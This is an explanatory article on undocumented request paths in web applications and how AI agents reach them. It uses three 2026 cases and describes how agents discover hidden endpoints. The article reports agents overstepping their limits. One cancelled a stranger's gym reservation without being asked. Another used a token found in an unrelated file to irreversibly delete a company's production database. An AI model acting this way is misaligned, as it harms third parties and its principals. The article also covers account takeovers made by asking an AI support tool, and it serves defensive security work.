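# Undocumented paths in applications: why AI agents find them and how to close them

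## How a click becomes a request, and where an application's rules are checked

An application that people use over a network, such as a booking site or a banking app, has two parts. The interface is the screens, buttons and forms that a person sees. The back end is the server software that receives messages, applies the service's rules and changes the stored data. A request is a message that asks the back end to read or change something. The interface sends requests, but other programs can too, and these now include AI agents. An agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out steps towards a goal that a person has described. It may send a request that no button would send, and the back end may carry it out. This happened when an AI assistant took another customer off a gym's waiting list, an incident on which Australia's signals intelligence agency issued a public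 notice (ASD, 2026). An edge path is a request, or a sequence of requests, that the back end accepts but the interface would never produce.

### From the button to the database

In an invented booking application for a chain of climbing centres, a member opens the "My bookings" screen, sees two classes, and clicks "Cancel" beside booking number 118.

The click itself affects only the browser, where it runs code that came with the page. That code composes a request. In HTTP, the protocol that web browsers and servers use, a request has a method (roughly, a verb) and a target, and it may also carry details in header fields. Here the method is `DELETE` and the target is `/api/bookings/118`. One header field holds a token, a string of characters that the back end issued when the member logged in and that proves who the caller is.

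The target belongs to the application's API (application programming interface). *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an API as a collection of commands or endpoints that operate on data, through which two pieces of software communicate. An endpoint is one address or named operation in that collection. "Cancel booking" is an endpoint, and 118 identifies the booking to cancel.

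The token has to travel with every request because HTTP is stateless. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke), the current standard, defines this as meaning that each request can be understood on its own. It forbids a server to assume that two requests on one connection come from the same program, unless the connection is secured and specific to that program. So the back end can't rely on a login from a minute ago unless the new request carries proof of it.

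In a larger system, the request first reaches a gateway. As Chandramouli and Butcher describe it, the gateway matches the request to an endpoint, applies that endpoint's policy (such as authentication or a limit on how many requests a caller may send) and passes it to the service that does the work. The service finds booking 118 in the database, marks it as cancelled and frees the place. It then sends back a response with a three-digit status code for the outcome, and the page redraws the list with one booking on it.

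Before changing the database, the back end should make two separate checks. Authentication establishes who is making the request by confirming that the token is genuine and belongs to this member. Authorization decides whether that caller may do this action to this item, such as whether this member may cancel booking 118. HTTP has a different refusal code for each check, but the names are confusing. Code 401, "Unauthorized", means that the request lacks valid credentials, so authentication has failed. Fielding and colleagues provide code 403, "Forbidden", for a server that understood the request but refuses to authorize it.

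A developer can write the first check and forget the second. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on finding such omissions in source code, gives an example a few lines long. An endpoint returns an invoice by its number. It requires a login but accepts any logged-in caller. The code then fetches whichever invoice the request names without comparing the invoice's account with the caller's, so any customer can read any other customer's invoices by changing the number. The fix is to add a condition to the database query requiring that the invoice belong to the caller's account.

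Duarte and colleagues add that the unrepaired code would be correct in an application where invoices are shared documents. It is a defect here only because this business has a rule that invoices are private. A general-purpose login check cannot contain that rule, so someone has to write it into the back end.

### What hiding a button does

Often an application enforces a rule only in its interface. Staff at the climbing centres can cancel a whole class, and the page's code shows the cancel button only to them. Hiding the button from members doesn't change the endpoint that handles the cancellation. Unless the back end checks the caller's role, the endpoint will accept a member's request just as it accepts a manager's.

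The reference page *Broken function level authorization* describes APIs that rely on the client, the program that sends the requests, to keep users to the operations they are allowed. Attackers work out the "hidden" administrative operations and call them directly. Knowing the address can be enough, as can using a different method on an address the caller already knows. Greyed-out dates in a calendar, a maximum on a form field, and a "Confirm" button that stays inactive until a payment goes through give no stronger protection. These controls all run on the user's own device, and a request created outside the interface bypasses them.

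HTTP does not require requests to an application's back end to come from that application's own interface. Browsers are the most familiar clients, Fielding and colleagues write, but they are only a small percentage of the programs that send requests. Their other examples include command-line tools, mobile apps, household appliances and light bulbs. A human doesn't have to be present. A server can handle each request in isolation, without tying it to a type of client or to a "predetermined sequence of application steps". Fielding and colleagues present this as a strength because it lets very different programs use the same services. It also means that developers who want an application's steps taken in order have to enforce that order in the back end.

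### Three sets of requests

Some notation makes the gap easier to measure. Fix one user and one moment, and let

- U be the set of requests the interface can produce for that user at that moment,
- A be the set of requests the back end accepts, meaning that it carries them out and does not refuse them,
- P be the set of requests the service's rules permit.

Edge paths are requests in A but outside U, while harm comes from any request in A but outside P. Duarte and colleagues write the core of P as a relation, permitted(u, r), which holds when caller u may act on resource r. The definition of P used here is slightly broader because it also includes rules about timing and order.

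The booking application has 340 bookings, with one possible cancellation request for each. The member holds 2 of them and sees two "Cancel" buttons, so U contains 2 requests. Members may cancel only their own bookings, so P contains the same 2. If the endpoint checks only the token, A contains all 340, and 338 of the requests that the back end would accept from this member break the rules. A tester who clicked every button would send both requests in U, see both succeed and find nothing wrong. Adding the ownership check reduces A to 2 without changing any screen.

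A partly correct check leaves part of the gap open. If the back end verifies only that the booking is at the member's own branch, and that branch has 120 of the 340 bookings, including the member's two, then A shrinks to 120 and 118 accepted requests still break the rules. Duarte and colleagues count a check that enforces the wrong relation as an authorization failure, just like a missing one. *Broken object level authorization*, another reference page, recommends using long random booking numbers alongside proper checks, because callers can count through consecutive numbers. On their own, random numbers only make the 338 requests harder to guess, and the back end would still accept every one from a caller who got the numbers another way.

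Edge paths can be legitimate. Suppose the chain publishes an API for its members' own software, and one of its requests, which no screen has a button for, returns the caller's bookings as a calendar file. A member's script that sends this request every morning is outside U but inside both A and P. Such arrangements are ordinary. Chandramouli and Butcher divide network APIs into those for customers, those for partners and those for an organisation's internal use, and the first two kinds are expected to be called by programs that outsiders wrote. A back end that refused everything outside U would block the calendar script as well as the 338 bad cancellations. The aim is for every request in A to be in P, wherever it came from.

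The sets also change over time. Suppose members may cancel up to two hours before a class. A member loads the page at 3:55 for a class at 6:00 and clicks "Cancel" at 4:05. The button is still on the screen, so the request is in U, but it left P at 4:00. The ordinary interface has produced a forbidden request without any edge path, and only a check on the server when the request arrives can stop it.

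Duarte and colleagues drew their test cases from 25 open-source applications, which have a median of 220 routes; the largest has 999. A route is roughly an endpoint together with the code that serves it, and each one can have its own gap between A and P. A request can also do damage without changing anything. Duarte and colleagues report that in November 2025 a broken check in the API of OpenReview, a platform for scientific peer review, exposed the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for more than 10,000 conference submissions. People who obtained the data harassed reviewers and offered them bribes.

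### Four kinds of rule

Most of the rules that decide what belongs in P are of four kinds: who owns an item, what role the caller has, what order the steps come in, and what limits of time or quantity apply. The usual names for failures to enforce these rules come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a foundation that publishes free security guidance. OWASP lists the ten main API risks separately from its better-known list for web applications, and Cloudflare's *What is the OWASP API Security Top 10?* dates the latest edition of the API list to 2023. That list matches two of the four kinds of rule well and the other two poorly.

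| Kind of rule | In the booking application | OWASP's name for the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of an item | Members may cancel only their own bookings | Broken Object Level Authorization (API1:2023) |
| Role | Only staff may cancel a whole class | Broken Function Level Authorization (API5:2023) |
| Order of steps | Payment comes before confirmation | No exact name in the API list; "Circumvention of Work Flows" in the testing guide |
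| Limits of time or quantity | No booking more than 14 days ahead | No exact name in the API list; the nearest is Unrestricted Access to Sensitive Business Flows (API6:2023) |

Ownership and role failures are both forms of broken access control, which means a missing or wrong authorization check. They differ in which part of the request is not allowed. An ownership failure lets a member cancel someone else's booking by sending that booking's number to an endpoint that members are supposed to use. A role failure lets a member use an endpoint that should be closed to members entirely, such as the one that cancels a whole class.

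An application that lets users skip steps or exceed limits has a business-logic vulnerability. The user breaks a rule specific to the application, even though each operation is valid on its own. OWASP's *Testing for business logic* illustrates the problem with a user who jumps ahead from step 1 of a three-step process. The testing guide's entry on the subject, reproduced in Y-Security's *Testing for the Circumvention of Work Flows* (2026), requires the application's logic to make users complete the steps in the correct order. Confirming a booking is in P only after the payment has gone through, so the back end needs a record of how far each booking has got, which a valid token does not supply.

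The table's name for limits, *Unrestricted Access to Sensitive Business Flows*, fits only loosely because that entry is mainly about automation, such as programs that act faster than any human bidder in an auction. A member who makes a single booking 90 days ahead has broken the 14-day rule without automating anything. Unrestricted Resource Consumption (API4:2023) is not a better match, although its name sounds closer. *OWASP API Security Top 10*, by the software company WSO2, maps that entry to list limits and resource ceilings, which protect the server from overload and do not affect who gets a place in a class.

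OWASP (2025) acknowledged this gap when it announced a conference talk on a new list devoted to business logic, describing its existing lists as often focused on technical flaws at the expense of workflows. The new list, as reproduced by the security vendor Wallarm, includes Missing Transition Validation, which concerns moves from one step of a workflow to another, and Action Limit Overrun, which concerns repeated or badly synchronised requests that get past a usage limit, such as redeeming a coupon too often. The fourth version of OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard, a checklist, already covered both subjects. It requires an application to process a user's steps only in sequence and to enforce appropriate limits on specific business actions. Anyone who audits an application against the ten API risks alone could check ownership and role thoroughly and still miss problems with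 step order and usage limits.

### The loop an agent runs

An agent works in a simple loop. A tutorial from freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, describes the loop for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. A program around the language model, called the runtime, passes the model the user's goal and the conversation so far. The model returns either plain text, which ends the loop, or a tool call, which names a tool and its inputs. The runtime runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. If the goal is "cancel my Thursday class" and the tool is a browser in which the agent only clicks what is on the page, its requests stay within U. If the tool sends HTTP requests directly, the screen no longer limits the agent, and it can make any request in A that the model manages to compose. In the version of the application that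 checks only the token, cancelling the member's own booking 118 and cancelling a stranger's booking 119 return the same success code, which the model then uses to choose its next step.

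## Three cases from 2026 and the check each back end lacked

In April 2026 an agent cancelled a stranger's place in a real gym's booking system, as in the invented example with booking 119, and the back end accepted the request. The same month another agent deleted a company's live database with a single request. At the end of May, Meta discovered that people had been taking over Instagram accounts by asking its AI support tool for password resets. Judging by the published accounts, each organisation already enforced the right rule somewhere in its system, but not on the route the damaging request took.

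### The gym booking

The user was Andrew Bird, whom Men's Fitness identifies as head of AI at Affinda, an Australian technology company. According to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, which republishes a BBC report, he ran OpenClaw on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and sent it instructions over WhatsApp. The agent already handled his email, calendar and restaurant bookings. In April he asked it to get a place in a pilates class that often filled up. The AI Incident Database's entry *Andrew Bird* dates the incident to 30 April and describes the gym software's API as GraphQL. GraphQL requests normally all go to one address, and the body of each request names the operation to run.

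The agent found that it could book further ahead than the gym allowed. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says it could book months beyond the limit, while Cyber Daily's *Fitness phreak* (2026) says weeks. Most accounts say the agent made these bookings, but Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* says it only offered Bird the option. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, this was possible because the website showed members a limit that the underlying software did not enforce.

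Bird was also fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* quotes the agent's reply that the API had "zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations". The agent said it had tried cancelling the reservation of the person who was first in line, that this had worked, and that Bird was now third.

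Removing one person moved Bird from fourth place to third, so two people were still ahead of him. IBTimes UK writes that the agent took the top position for him, which contradicts the agent's own message. ASD's notice of 11 August also slightly overstated the result when it said the removal had achieved the task Bird requested, since he moved up only one of the three places needed and somebody else lost their place.

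Bird told the agent to put the removed member back, and at 8:48 that evening it answered that it couldn't. `createReservation` and `joinWaitlist` had returned 403 Forbidden when the agent tried to act for another user. Only `cancelReservation` lacked that check. The removed member would have to rejoin at the back of the queue, behind Bird.

That message is the most informative part of the record, though The Next Web points out that most retellings left it out. A back end can refuse a caller for acting on another user's behalf only if it has identified the caller. So the agent was almost certainly logged in, most likely as Bird himself, although none of these accounts describes the token it carried. Men's Fitness adds that no stolen password was involved.

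The message also shows where the two flaws were. `createReservation` checked whose name the booking was in but apparently not how far ahead it was. `cancelReservation` did not check whose booking the caller was cancelling. A tester who tried only to make bookings in other members' names would have been correctly refused every time and missed both flaws.

The agent also gave Bird the removed member's user identifier, a short prefix followed by 32 hexadecimal digits. There are 16³² (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible strings of 32 hexadecimal digits, so if the identifier is genuine, the agent did not guess it and must have received it in a response from the back end.

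The agent apologised and said it would do a dry run, a trial that changes nothing, before any future live call. Bird had it draft an email reporting the flaw to the software provider and approved the message before it went out. Nobody seems to have told the removed member what happened. ABC News, which broke the story on 10 August, named neither the gym nor the provider. The provider told ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters, so it has neither confirmed the flaw nor announced a repair.

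### How far to trust the gym story

Almost everything above comes from a single source, Bird. ABC's reporters had his account and his messages with the agent. Information Age reproduces some of those messages and credits ABC. ASD attributes the events to ABC's report and adds no finding of its own, so the government notice does not independently confirm them. Bird declined the BBC's request for an interview. He described the incident in a blog post at the time but has since deleted it without explaining why.

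Information Age quotes the most upvoted comment in a Reddit discussion, whose writer took Bird's claims with "a huge grain of salt" because Bird sells AI products to businesses. Bonk (2026), in *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, also raised the cynical reading that stories about agents overreaching are quiet advertisements for them. The model's identity also rests on Bird's word, since the BBC took the name Opus 4.6 from his account. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the original story had not specified which Claude model was involved, and that the newest models from the leading companies usually refuse to do this sort of thing.

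These are reasons for caution, but none of them shows that the story is false. The flaw is common, and the details are consistent, because an API that refuses two operations and allows a third would produce exactly the messages that Bird received. But a language model can also write fluent, consistent text about requests it never sent. The provider's logs would show whether the story is true, but the provider has not commented.

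Accounts also differ on when the cancellation happened. The Next Web says the agent removed the other member before Bird asked about the waiting list, and Men's Fitness writes that it had "already cancelled" the place. Axios, Cyber Daily, Tom's Hardware and the BBC put the cancellation after his question. ABC's own report says the agent came back after the question and told Bird it had removed someone while testing its capabilities, but doesn't make clear when it did so.

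The order of events matters because people dispute whether Bird invited what the agent did. Florian Roth, a security researcher, argued that it is misleading to talk of a runaway agent, because Bird had asked to be moved to first place when the gym offered no legitimate way to do that. The Next Web replies that the cancellation came before he asked for anything, which holds only if it has read ABC correctly. Bonk sides with Bird for a different reason, arguing that booking things is the standard demonstration of what agents are for and that nobody should have to tell an agent not to hack anything.

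Roth has a point that the question was an odd one to ask software that can act. Still, even in the order of events least favourable to Bird, he asked only whether something was possible, and the agent did it to a person he had never mentioned. In the other order, he had not even asked when the agent acted. The difference could matter to a court deciding who is liable, but either way the back end would have accepted the same request from any member who knew how to send it.

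### PocketOS and Railway

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to run their reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On Friday 24 April, an agent in the code editor Cursor, also running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working for PocketOS. Crane, the company's founder, describes what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he published while Railway was still looking for the data.

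The agent was working on a routine task in staging, a copy of the system where developers try out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files. It searched for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent a single `volumeDelete` request with the volume's identifier to Railway's GraphQL API. The volume held production data, the live records of PocketOS and its customers. The deletion took nine seconds. When Crane later asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

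On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, so all reservations and new customer records since then were gone. He spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which the company published on 29 April. Both sides print the same command, so nobody disputes what the agent sent, though they disagree about a good deal else. The evidence is therefore much stronger than in the gym's case.

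The request carried a valid token, and Railway's API handled it as it would a request from a developer's command-line tool or an automated deployment script. When a customer deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the deletion was scheduled for 48 hours later and the customer could cancel it in the meantime, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately and could not be undone.

This was an edge path, since no button in the dashboard could produce an immediate deletion. It is less clear whether the request also broke a rule. An ownership check would have passed, because the volume belonged to the account whose token the agent was using, and the account's owner was entitled to delete it. But Abdelwahab also says Railway's philosophy is that customers can undo every action. If that counts as a rule of the service, Railway was enforcing it in the interface but not in the API.

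Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which customers reach a service, and did not know it could delete anything. He writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace or to a single environment within one project, and explains that Crane's token covered the whole account because the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

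That answers part of the complaint. As Abdelwahab describes them, Railway's account, workspace and project tokens are limited only by which projects they can reach. Only third-party apps get finer permissions. A token confined to staging should have prevented the deletion. But a token for managing customers' web addresses would probably have to work in PocketOS's production environment, and even if it were confined to that environment, it might have deleted the same volume.

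The recovery took about three days. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could get the data back. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. Crane had believed the backups were gone because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. According to Abdelwahab, the old API route had also deleted the backups' entries, so they looked unavailable on screen, but Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disaster recovery, even for customers who have not set up backups. Customers could not see those copies or restore from them without Railway's help.

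Railway then changed the API to match the dashboard. Abdelwahab writes that all deletions are now soft deletes, which mark data as deleted but keep it recoverable for 48 hours. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make it clearer to anyone creating a token what that token can do.

The extent of the repair is less certain. In *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, Railway customer whoszsubham (2026) asked for help after mistakenly deleting a live project through the command-line tool on 18 June, seven weeks after Railway's announcement. Railway's support worker replied that deletions through the command line or the API were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Railway had said it was ending that arrangement. The change may have covered single volumes but not whole projects, or the support worker may have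 been describing the old behaviour. Either way, anyone relying on the 48-hour window should first test it on something disposable.

The safeguard also doesn't cover data deleted by a command inside the database. Another customer, docrocket-mad, lost business records that way and asked for the same rescue that PocketOS got, in a thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The reply pinned as the solution explained that Railway has safeguards for deleted volumes, but this volume was intact and only its contents were gone. Railway could not reverse a command inside the database unless the customer had made backups. An agent with a database password could do the same damage as the one at PocketOS without sending a request to Railway's API.

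### Instagram's account recovery

In the third case, people sent the messages to the service's own AI system. In March, Meta announced that it was extending AI support, including the ability to reset passwords, to all Facebook and Instagram accounts. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* describes a video that circulated among hackers on Telegram. In the video, the attacker gives the support tool the victim's username, asks it to link a new email address to the account and promises to send the code.

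Attackers reportedly took over accounts including those of the Obama White House, the cosmetics chain Sephora, and John Bentivegna, the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. According to SecurityWeek, many high-profile accounts reportedly ended up for sale on the dark web.

Meta explained the failure in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to the attorney general of Nebraska. The tool, which Meta calls High Touch Support, helps people who have lost access to their accounts, and they can ask it to email them a password reset link. The back end should have compared the address in the request with the address on the account and refused if they differed. Because of a bug in what Meta calls a separate code path, it did not, and it sent the link to whatever address the caller had supplied. The caller could then choose a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned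 on two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides the password.

In the video, the attacker asks the tool to attach a new address to the account, while in the letter, Meta describes a link sent to an address that was never attached. The same missing comparison could explain both, but the letter does not mention any change to the stored address.

Meta maintains that the tool worked as intended, which is fair in a narrow sense, because the tool passed on a request that other code should have refused. 404 Media points instead to the risk of giving a chatbot critical support functions. Both explanations can be true. A human support worker submitting the same request would have triggered the same faulty code, but might first have questioned a request to change the email address on the Obama White House account. Meta puts the fault in the right place but says little about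 why the tool went into service before anyone had tested that comparison.

A developer can list what a form is able to send, because its fields and buttons are fixed. In a chat, though, callers can type any address they like, and the tool turns it into a request. Meta's own interface produced the fraudulent resets, so they were not edge paths in the strict sense. Like the climbing centre's late cancellation, which came from an ordinary button, they were forbidden requests sent through the normal interface.

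SecurityWeek reports that Meta told Maine's attorney general that 20,225 people were potentially affected. The Nebraska letter lists 37 potentially affected users and explains how Meta counted them. Meta included users without two-factor authentication whose passwords had been reset through the tool and whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably entered. It calls the result an upper bound because some of those users may have reset their own passwords and logged in themselves. This is an upper bound only on stolen accounts, since the count excludes faulty resets where the back end sent a link to the wrong address but two-factor authentication stopped the login.

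Meta discovered the problem on 31 May. The same day, it switched the tool off and cancelled every outstanding reset link from the faulty path. It then locked the affected accounts behind a security check and told their users to choose new passwords. When Meta wrote to Nebraska, it had not yet notified those users, and it promised to fix the address comparison before restoring the tool.

### What was missing, side by side

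| | Gym booking | PocketOS and Railway | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sent the request | An OpenClaw agent working for a member | A Cursor agent working for the customer | People, through Meta's AI support tool |
| What proof of identity or rights it carried | Not reported; probably the member's own login | A valid token for the whole account, found in an unrelated file | A username and an email address of the caller's choosing |
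| What the back end failed to check or enforce | Whether the cancelled place belonged to the caller; how far ahead a booking was | The 48-hour delay that applied in the dashboard; any limit tying the token to domain settings | Whether the address matched the one on the account |
| Whether anyone could undo it | The agent could not; the member had to rejoin at the back | The customer could not; Railway restored the data after about three days | Meta could lock the accounts again, but not take back anything intruders had read |

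An ownership check would have prevented the gym cancellation, but it would not have helped PocketOS, the Railway customer, because its own account owned the volume. Instagram's failure was in authentication, which comes before any ownership check. The service uses reset links to help establish who someone is, so once a stranger had logged in with one, every later ownership check would have treated the stranger as the account's owner. Auditing an application for missing ownership checks is sensible, but it will miss the kinds of fault that hurt PocketOS and Instagram's users.

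The developers in these cases seem to have known the rule that their software failed to enforce. The gym software's developers had written an ownership check for two operations out of three. Railway had built the 48-hour delay into its dashboard. Meta's phrase about a separate code path suggests, but doesn't prove, that the usual recovery route compared the addresses. This makes the gaps easier to look for, because one part of an application can show how another should behave. If one route to an operation refuses or delays a request, every other route to that operation should do the same. So should routes to the opposite operation, such as cancelling a booking rather than making one.

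None of the three faults needed an AI agent to exploit it. A gym member who could inspect web traffic might have sent the cancellation by hand, and the Railway customer in June lost a project through an ordinary mistake at the command line. The agents found faults that nobody had asked them to look for. Bird wanted a pilates class, and Crane wanted a routine job done in staging. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that AI had not created the gym's vulnerability and had only found it faster than a human would.

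Undoing the damage took more authority than causing it. At the gym, the agent needed only an ordinary member's access to remove another member from the list. Putting them back meant joining the list in that member's name, which the API rightly refuses. Even that would not have restored their first position, so only the provider's staff could have fully reversed the removal. PocketOS likewise depended on its host to recover data that the 48-hour delay would have let it recover itself.

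## How an agent gets from a sentence to a request no screen offers

Bird asked about a waiting list in an ordinary sentence, and the gym's back end received a `cancelReservation` request for another member's place. To get from the question to the request, an agent works out what state of the application would satisfy the user, chooses a tool, finds out which requests exist, sends one, and reads the reply before sending the next. Agents follow the same steps to order office laptops or count a colleague's code changes, and most of the research on this process concerns such chores.

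### From a wish to a state of the data

"Get me into Thursday's class" describes only a result. In the climbing centres' database, that result would be a booking record with the member's name, Thursday's class and the status "confirmed". Any sequence of requests that ends with that record in place satisfies the sentence as worded, whether or not the interface offers the sequence. An older automation script replays steps that a programmer wrote down, but a web agent, as *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) describes it, works out its own steps from the instruction and changes them as the page responds.

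Researchers who test agents also define success by the result. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 729 tasks in three business applications: ServiceNow for IT support, GitLab for software development, and ERPNext for accounts, stock and staff. For tasks that change data, a program compares the application's data before and after the run, whatever route the agent took. The agent gets no starting link, so it has to work out which pages or endpoints the goal involves.

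Bechard and colleagues had to rewrite some instructions for an agent without a screen. They changed "sort the list by priority" to "sort the incident list by priority" because the agent couldn't see which list was meant. A screen supplies context that a sentence leaves out, often including which actions the user may take.

### The tool sets the reach

Let K be the set of requests an agent can compose at a given moment with its tools and what it has learned so far. The agent's effective reach is the overlap of K and A, the set of requests the back end accepts. If the agent can only click on the page, K stays within U, the set of requests the interface itself makes. Other tools enlarge K.

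A shell is a command line on which the agent can run any program, including programs that send HTTP requests. An HTTP client only sends HTTP requests, using a method, an address and contents that the model supplies. In practice the difference is small. Bechard and colleagues ran a shell agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ServiceNow, and 97.3% of its tool calls were HTTP requests to the API. When they replaced the shell with a single HTTP tool, the success rate over all 729 tasks changed little, from 72.7% to 73.5%.

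Controlling an application through a browser often doesn't confine an agent to what the screen offers. The browser tool in the same experiments could also run code inside the page and list the requests the page had sent. Craft's *API Discovery*, a help page for a software company's agent, recommends using these two abilities together, so that the agent watches which requests a page makes and then sends its own. The browser automatically attaches the user's login cookies to these requests, so the agent needs no separate token, as Craft notes.

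Some developers give the agent a fixed list of narrow tools, each for one operation such as creating an incident report, but an agent can still act outside that list. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, Bechard and colleagues' agent used a tool for storing scripts to write code that the server then ran, and so reached data that none of its tools returned.

When an agent has both a browser and a shell, the model chooses between them. Bechard and colleagues instructed the agent to prefer the shell for working with records, but with Sonnet 4.6 it still made 82% of its ServiceNow calls through the browser and used the shell mostly to create records.

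### Where an agent learns which requests exist

The code a page loads has to contain, in some form, the requests its buttons send. It may also contain requests for screens this user never sees, such as the staff pages of the booking application. In *Beyond Browsing*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2024) still went through the code of websites with undocumented APIs themselves to extract the calls, then had the language model GPT-4o write a manual for them.

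An agent can also find undocumented requests in a page's traffic. Browsers have long had developer tools that list the requests a page sends and the replies. In 2022, jvns.ca's *how to use undocumented web apis* taught readers to search that list by hand for replies containing structured data. Martinez Carmona (2025), in *How to Discover Hidden APIs for Web Scraping using Chrome DevTools MCP*, calls the manual search tedious and instead uses an agent connected to Chrome's developer tools. Companies now offer the technique ready-made. Postman's *Use Agent Mode with web applications* describes an agent that operates a page while recording its traffic, and Nous Research's *Har Derived Api Client* instructs an agent to turn one recorded visit into a program that calls the site's private API.

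rentierdigital.xyz's *Chrome DevTools Protocol + Claude Code*, a personal blog post, gives an idea of the yield. In an afternoon, an agent with developer tools found 27 undocumented endpoints in the author's own installation of Ghost, a publishing program. One of them exported the database in a single call. An endpoint can be missing from the manual and still check its callers properly, so the 27 are not 27 flaws.

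A recording of ordinary use contains only requests that the interface produced, so they all lie in U. An agent leaves U when it treats a recorded request as a pattern and changes part of it. A member's request to cancel their own booking shows where the booking number goes, and nothing in the recording indicates that 118 is the only number allowed.

A published schema, a machine-readable list of operations and their fields, makes that inference unnecessary. GitLab's API had 988 endpoints when Song and colleagues used it. The full documentation was too long to include in the agent's instructions, so the agent received a short description of each endpoint and looked up the details of the few it needed.

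Often the model needs no manual because it saw the API, or many like it, in training. From an endpoint at `/api/bookings`, it can guess that there is another at `/api/classes`. Bechard and colleagues found that access to official documentation hardly changed the shell agent's overall success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 71.8% with documentation and 72.7% without, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79.2% with and 78.7% without. Documentation did help Sonnet by 4.7 points on ERPNext, the least common of the three applications. This may be because the models already knew the other two, though Bechard and colleagues acknowledge that differences in how the manuals are organised could also explain it.

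Field names can also be misleading. In ERPNext, setting the field `so_required` to 1 allows invoices without a sales order, although the name suggests that it makes one compulsory. An agent that had to allow such invoices saw the value 0, left it unchanged and failed the task, while an agent with the documentation succeeded.

An agent can save what it learns in one task and use it in later ones. Bechard and colleagues let the shell agent keep notes between tasks, and it wrote 38 files, mostly about which endpoints exist, which API field corresponds to each field on the screen, and what had gone wrong before. With the notes, Sonnet's success rate rose from 72.7% to 76.1%, and the average cost of a task fell from $0.56 to $0.38.

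### What an agent can learn from a reply

One ServiceNow task was to order a standard laptop with certain software from a catalogue. The agent found the item and its options. Its first two orders failed because the command line garbled the quotation marks, so it put the order in a file and sent the file to an endpoint called `order_now`. The task took seven tool calls. In another run, the agent had the official documentation, which did not include `order_now`, and spent 12 of its 19 calls searching it. It then followed the documented procedure, adding the laptop to a cart and checking out. The server returned a valid order number, but the order lacked the software and the run failed.

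An agent that receives code 200, "OK", can conclude that the back end accepted the address and form of its request, but not that the intended change happened. It usually also receives data, such as identifiers and field names, for the next request. ServiceNow, for example, lets an administrator act as another user. On tasks that required this, the shell agent found what looked like the right endpoint and received a 200, but the switch never took effect because it depended on cookies in a browser session. The shell agent failed all of these tasks, while the browser agent, which needed two clicks, completed 95% of them. A 200 also doesn't mean that the rules permit the request, as with the stranger's booking 119 at the climbing centre.

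Code 404, "Not Found", usually means that the agent guessed an address that doesn't exist. Each wrong guess uses one call and rules out one name. When asked to order an iPad, Bechard and colleagues' agent got 404s from wrong endpoints, tried others and completed the order. But a 404 doesn't prove that an address doesn't exist, because the HTTP standard lets a server answer 404 instead of 403 to hide a resource's existence from an unauthorised caller.

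An agent learns more from a 403, the reply that kept the gym agent from putting the removed member back. It learns that the operation probably exists and that this caller isn't allowed to use it this way. The sensible response is to stop or ask the user, but a model can instead treat the refusal as one more failed attempt and look for a different operation with a similar effect.

The text of an error message can matter more than the error code. Suppose a booking request has two fields in the wrong format, and the agent can think of six plausible formats for each, which makes 36 combinations to try. If the message states the expected format of both fields, only one combination is left. Developers write such messages for other developers, but a language model can read them just as well. Vaguer messages would slow an agent down, but they would also slow down honest programmers and wouldn't add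 the missing check.

Applications routinely refuse some of an agent's requests. Bechard and colleagues found that applications refused 31% of the shell agent's attempts to change data, compared with 2% for the agent with a fixed list of tools. In Sonnet's ServiceNow runs, successful and failed tasks had comparable rates of API errors. The agent generally recovered from individual errors, and the unsuccessful runs failed for other reasons.

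### A person, a scanner and an agent

Suppose Thursday's class at the climbing centre is full, a member is next on the waiting list, and the back end checks only the token. Her screen shows "Class full" and a button to leave the list. She can wait or call reception. She could also open the developer tools and study the traffic, but few people have the skill or would take the trouble for one class.

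A conventional scanner is a program that looks for weaknesses by following links and sending variations of the requests it finds. *endpoint discovery*, a documentation page from the security company Pentest-Tools.com, describes the link-following part as fast and good with large numbers of pages, but says it misses interactive flows and content that JavaScript creates in the browser. The company's AI browser agent reaches both but takes longer. A scanner set to try every booking number at the cancellation endpoint would cancel all 340 bookings and receive a success code for each. It could not tell the member's two bookings from the other 338 unless a tester had supplied that information. It also has no goal involving Thursday, so it would not treat any reply as more useful than the others.

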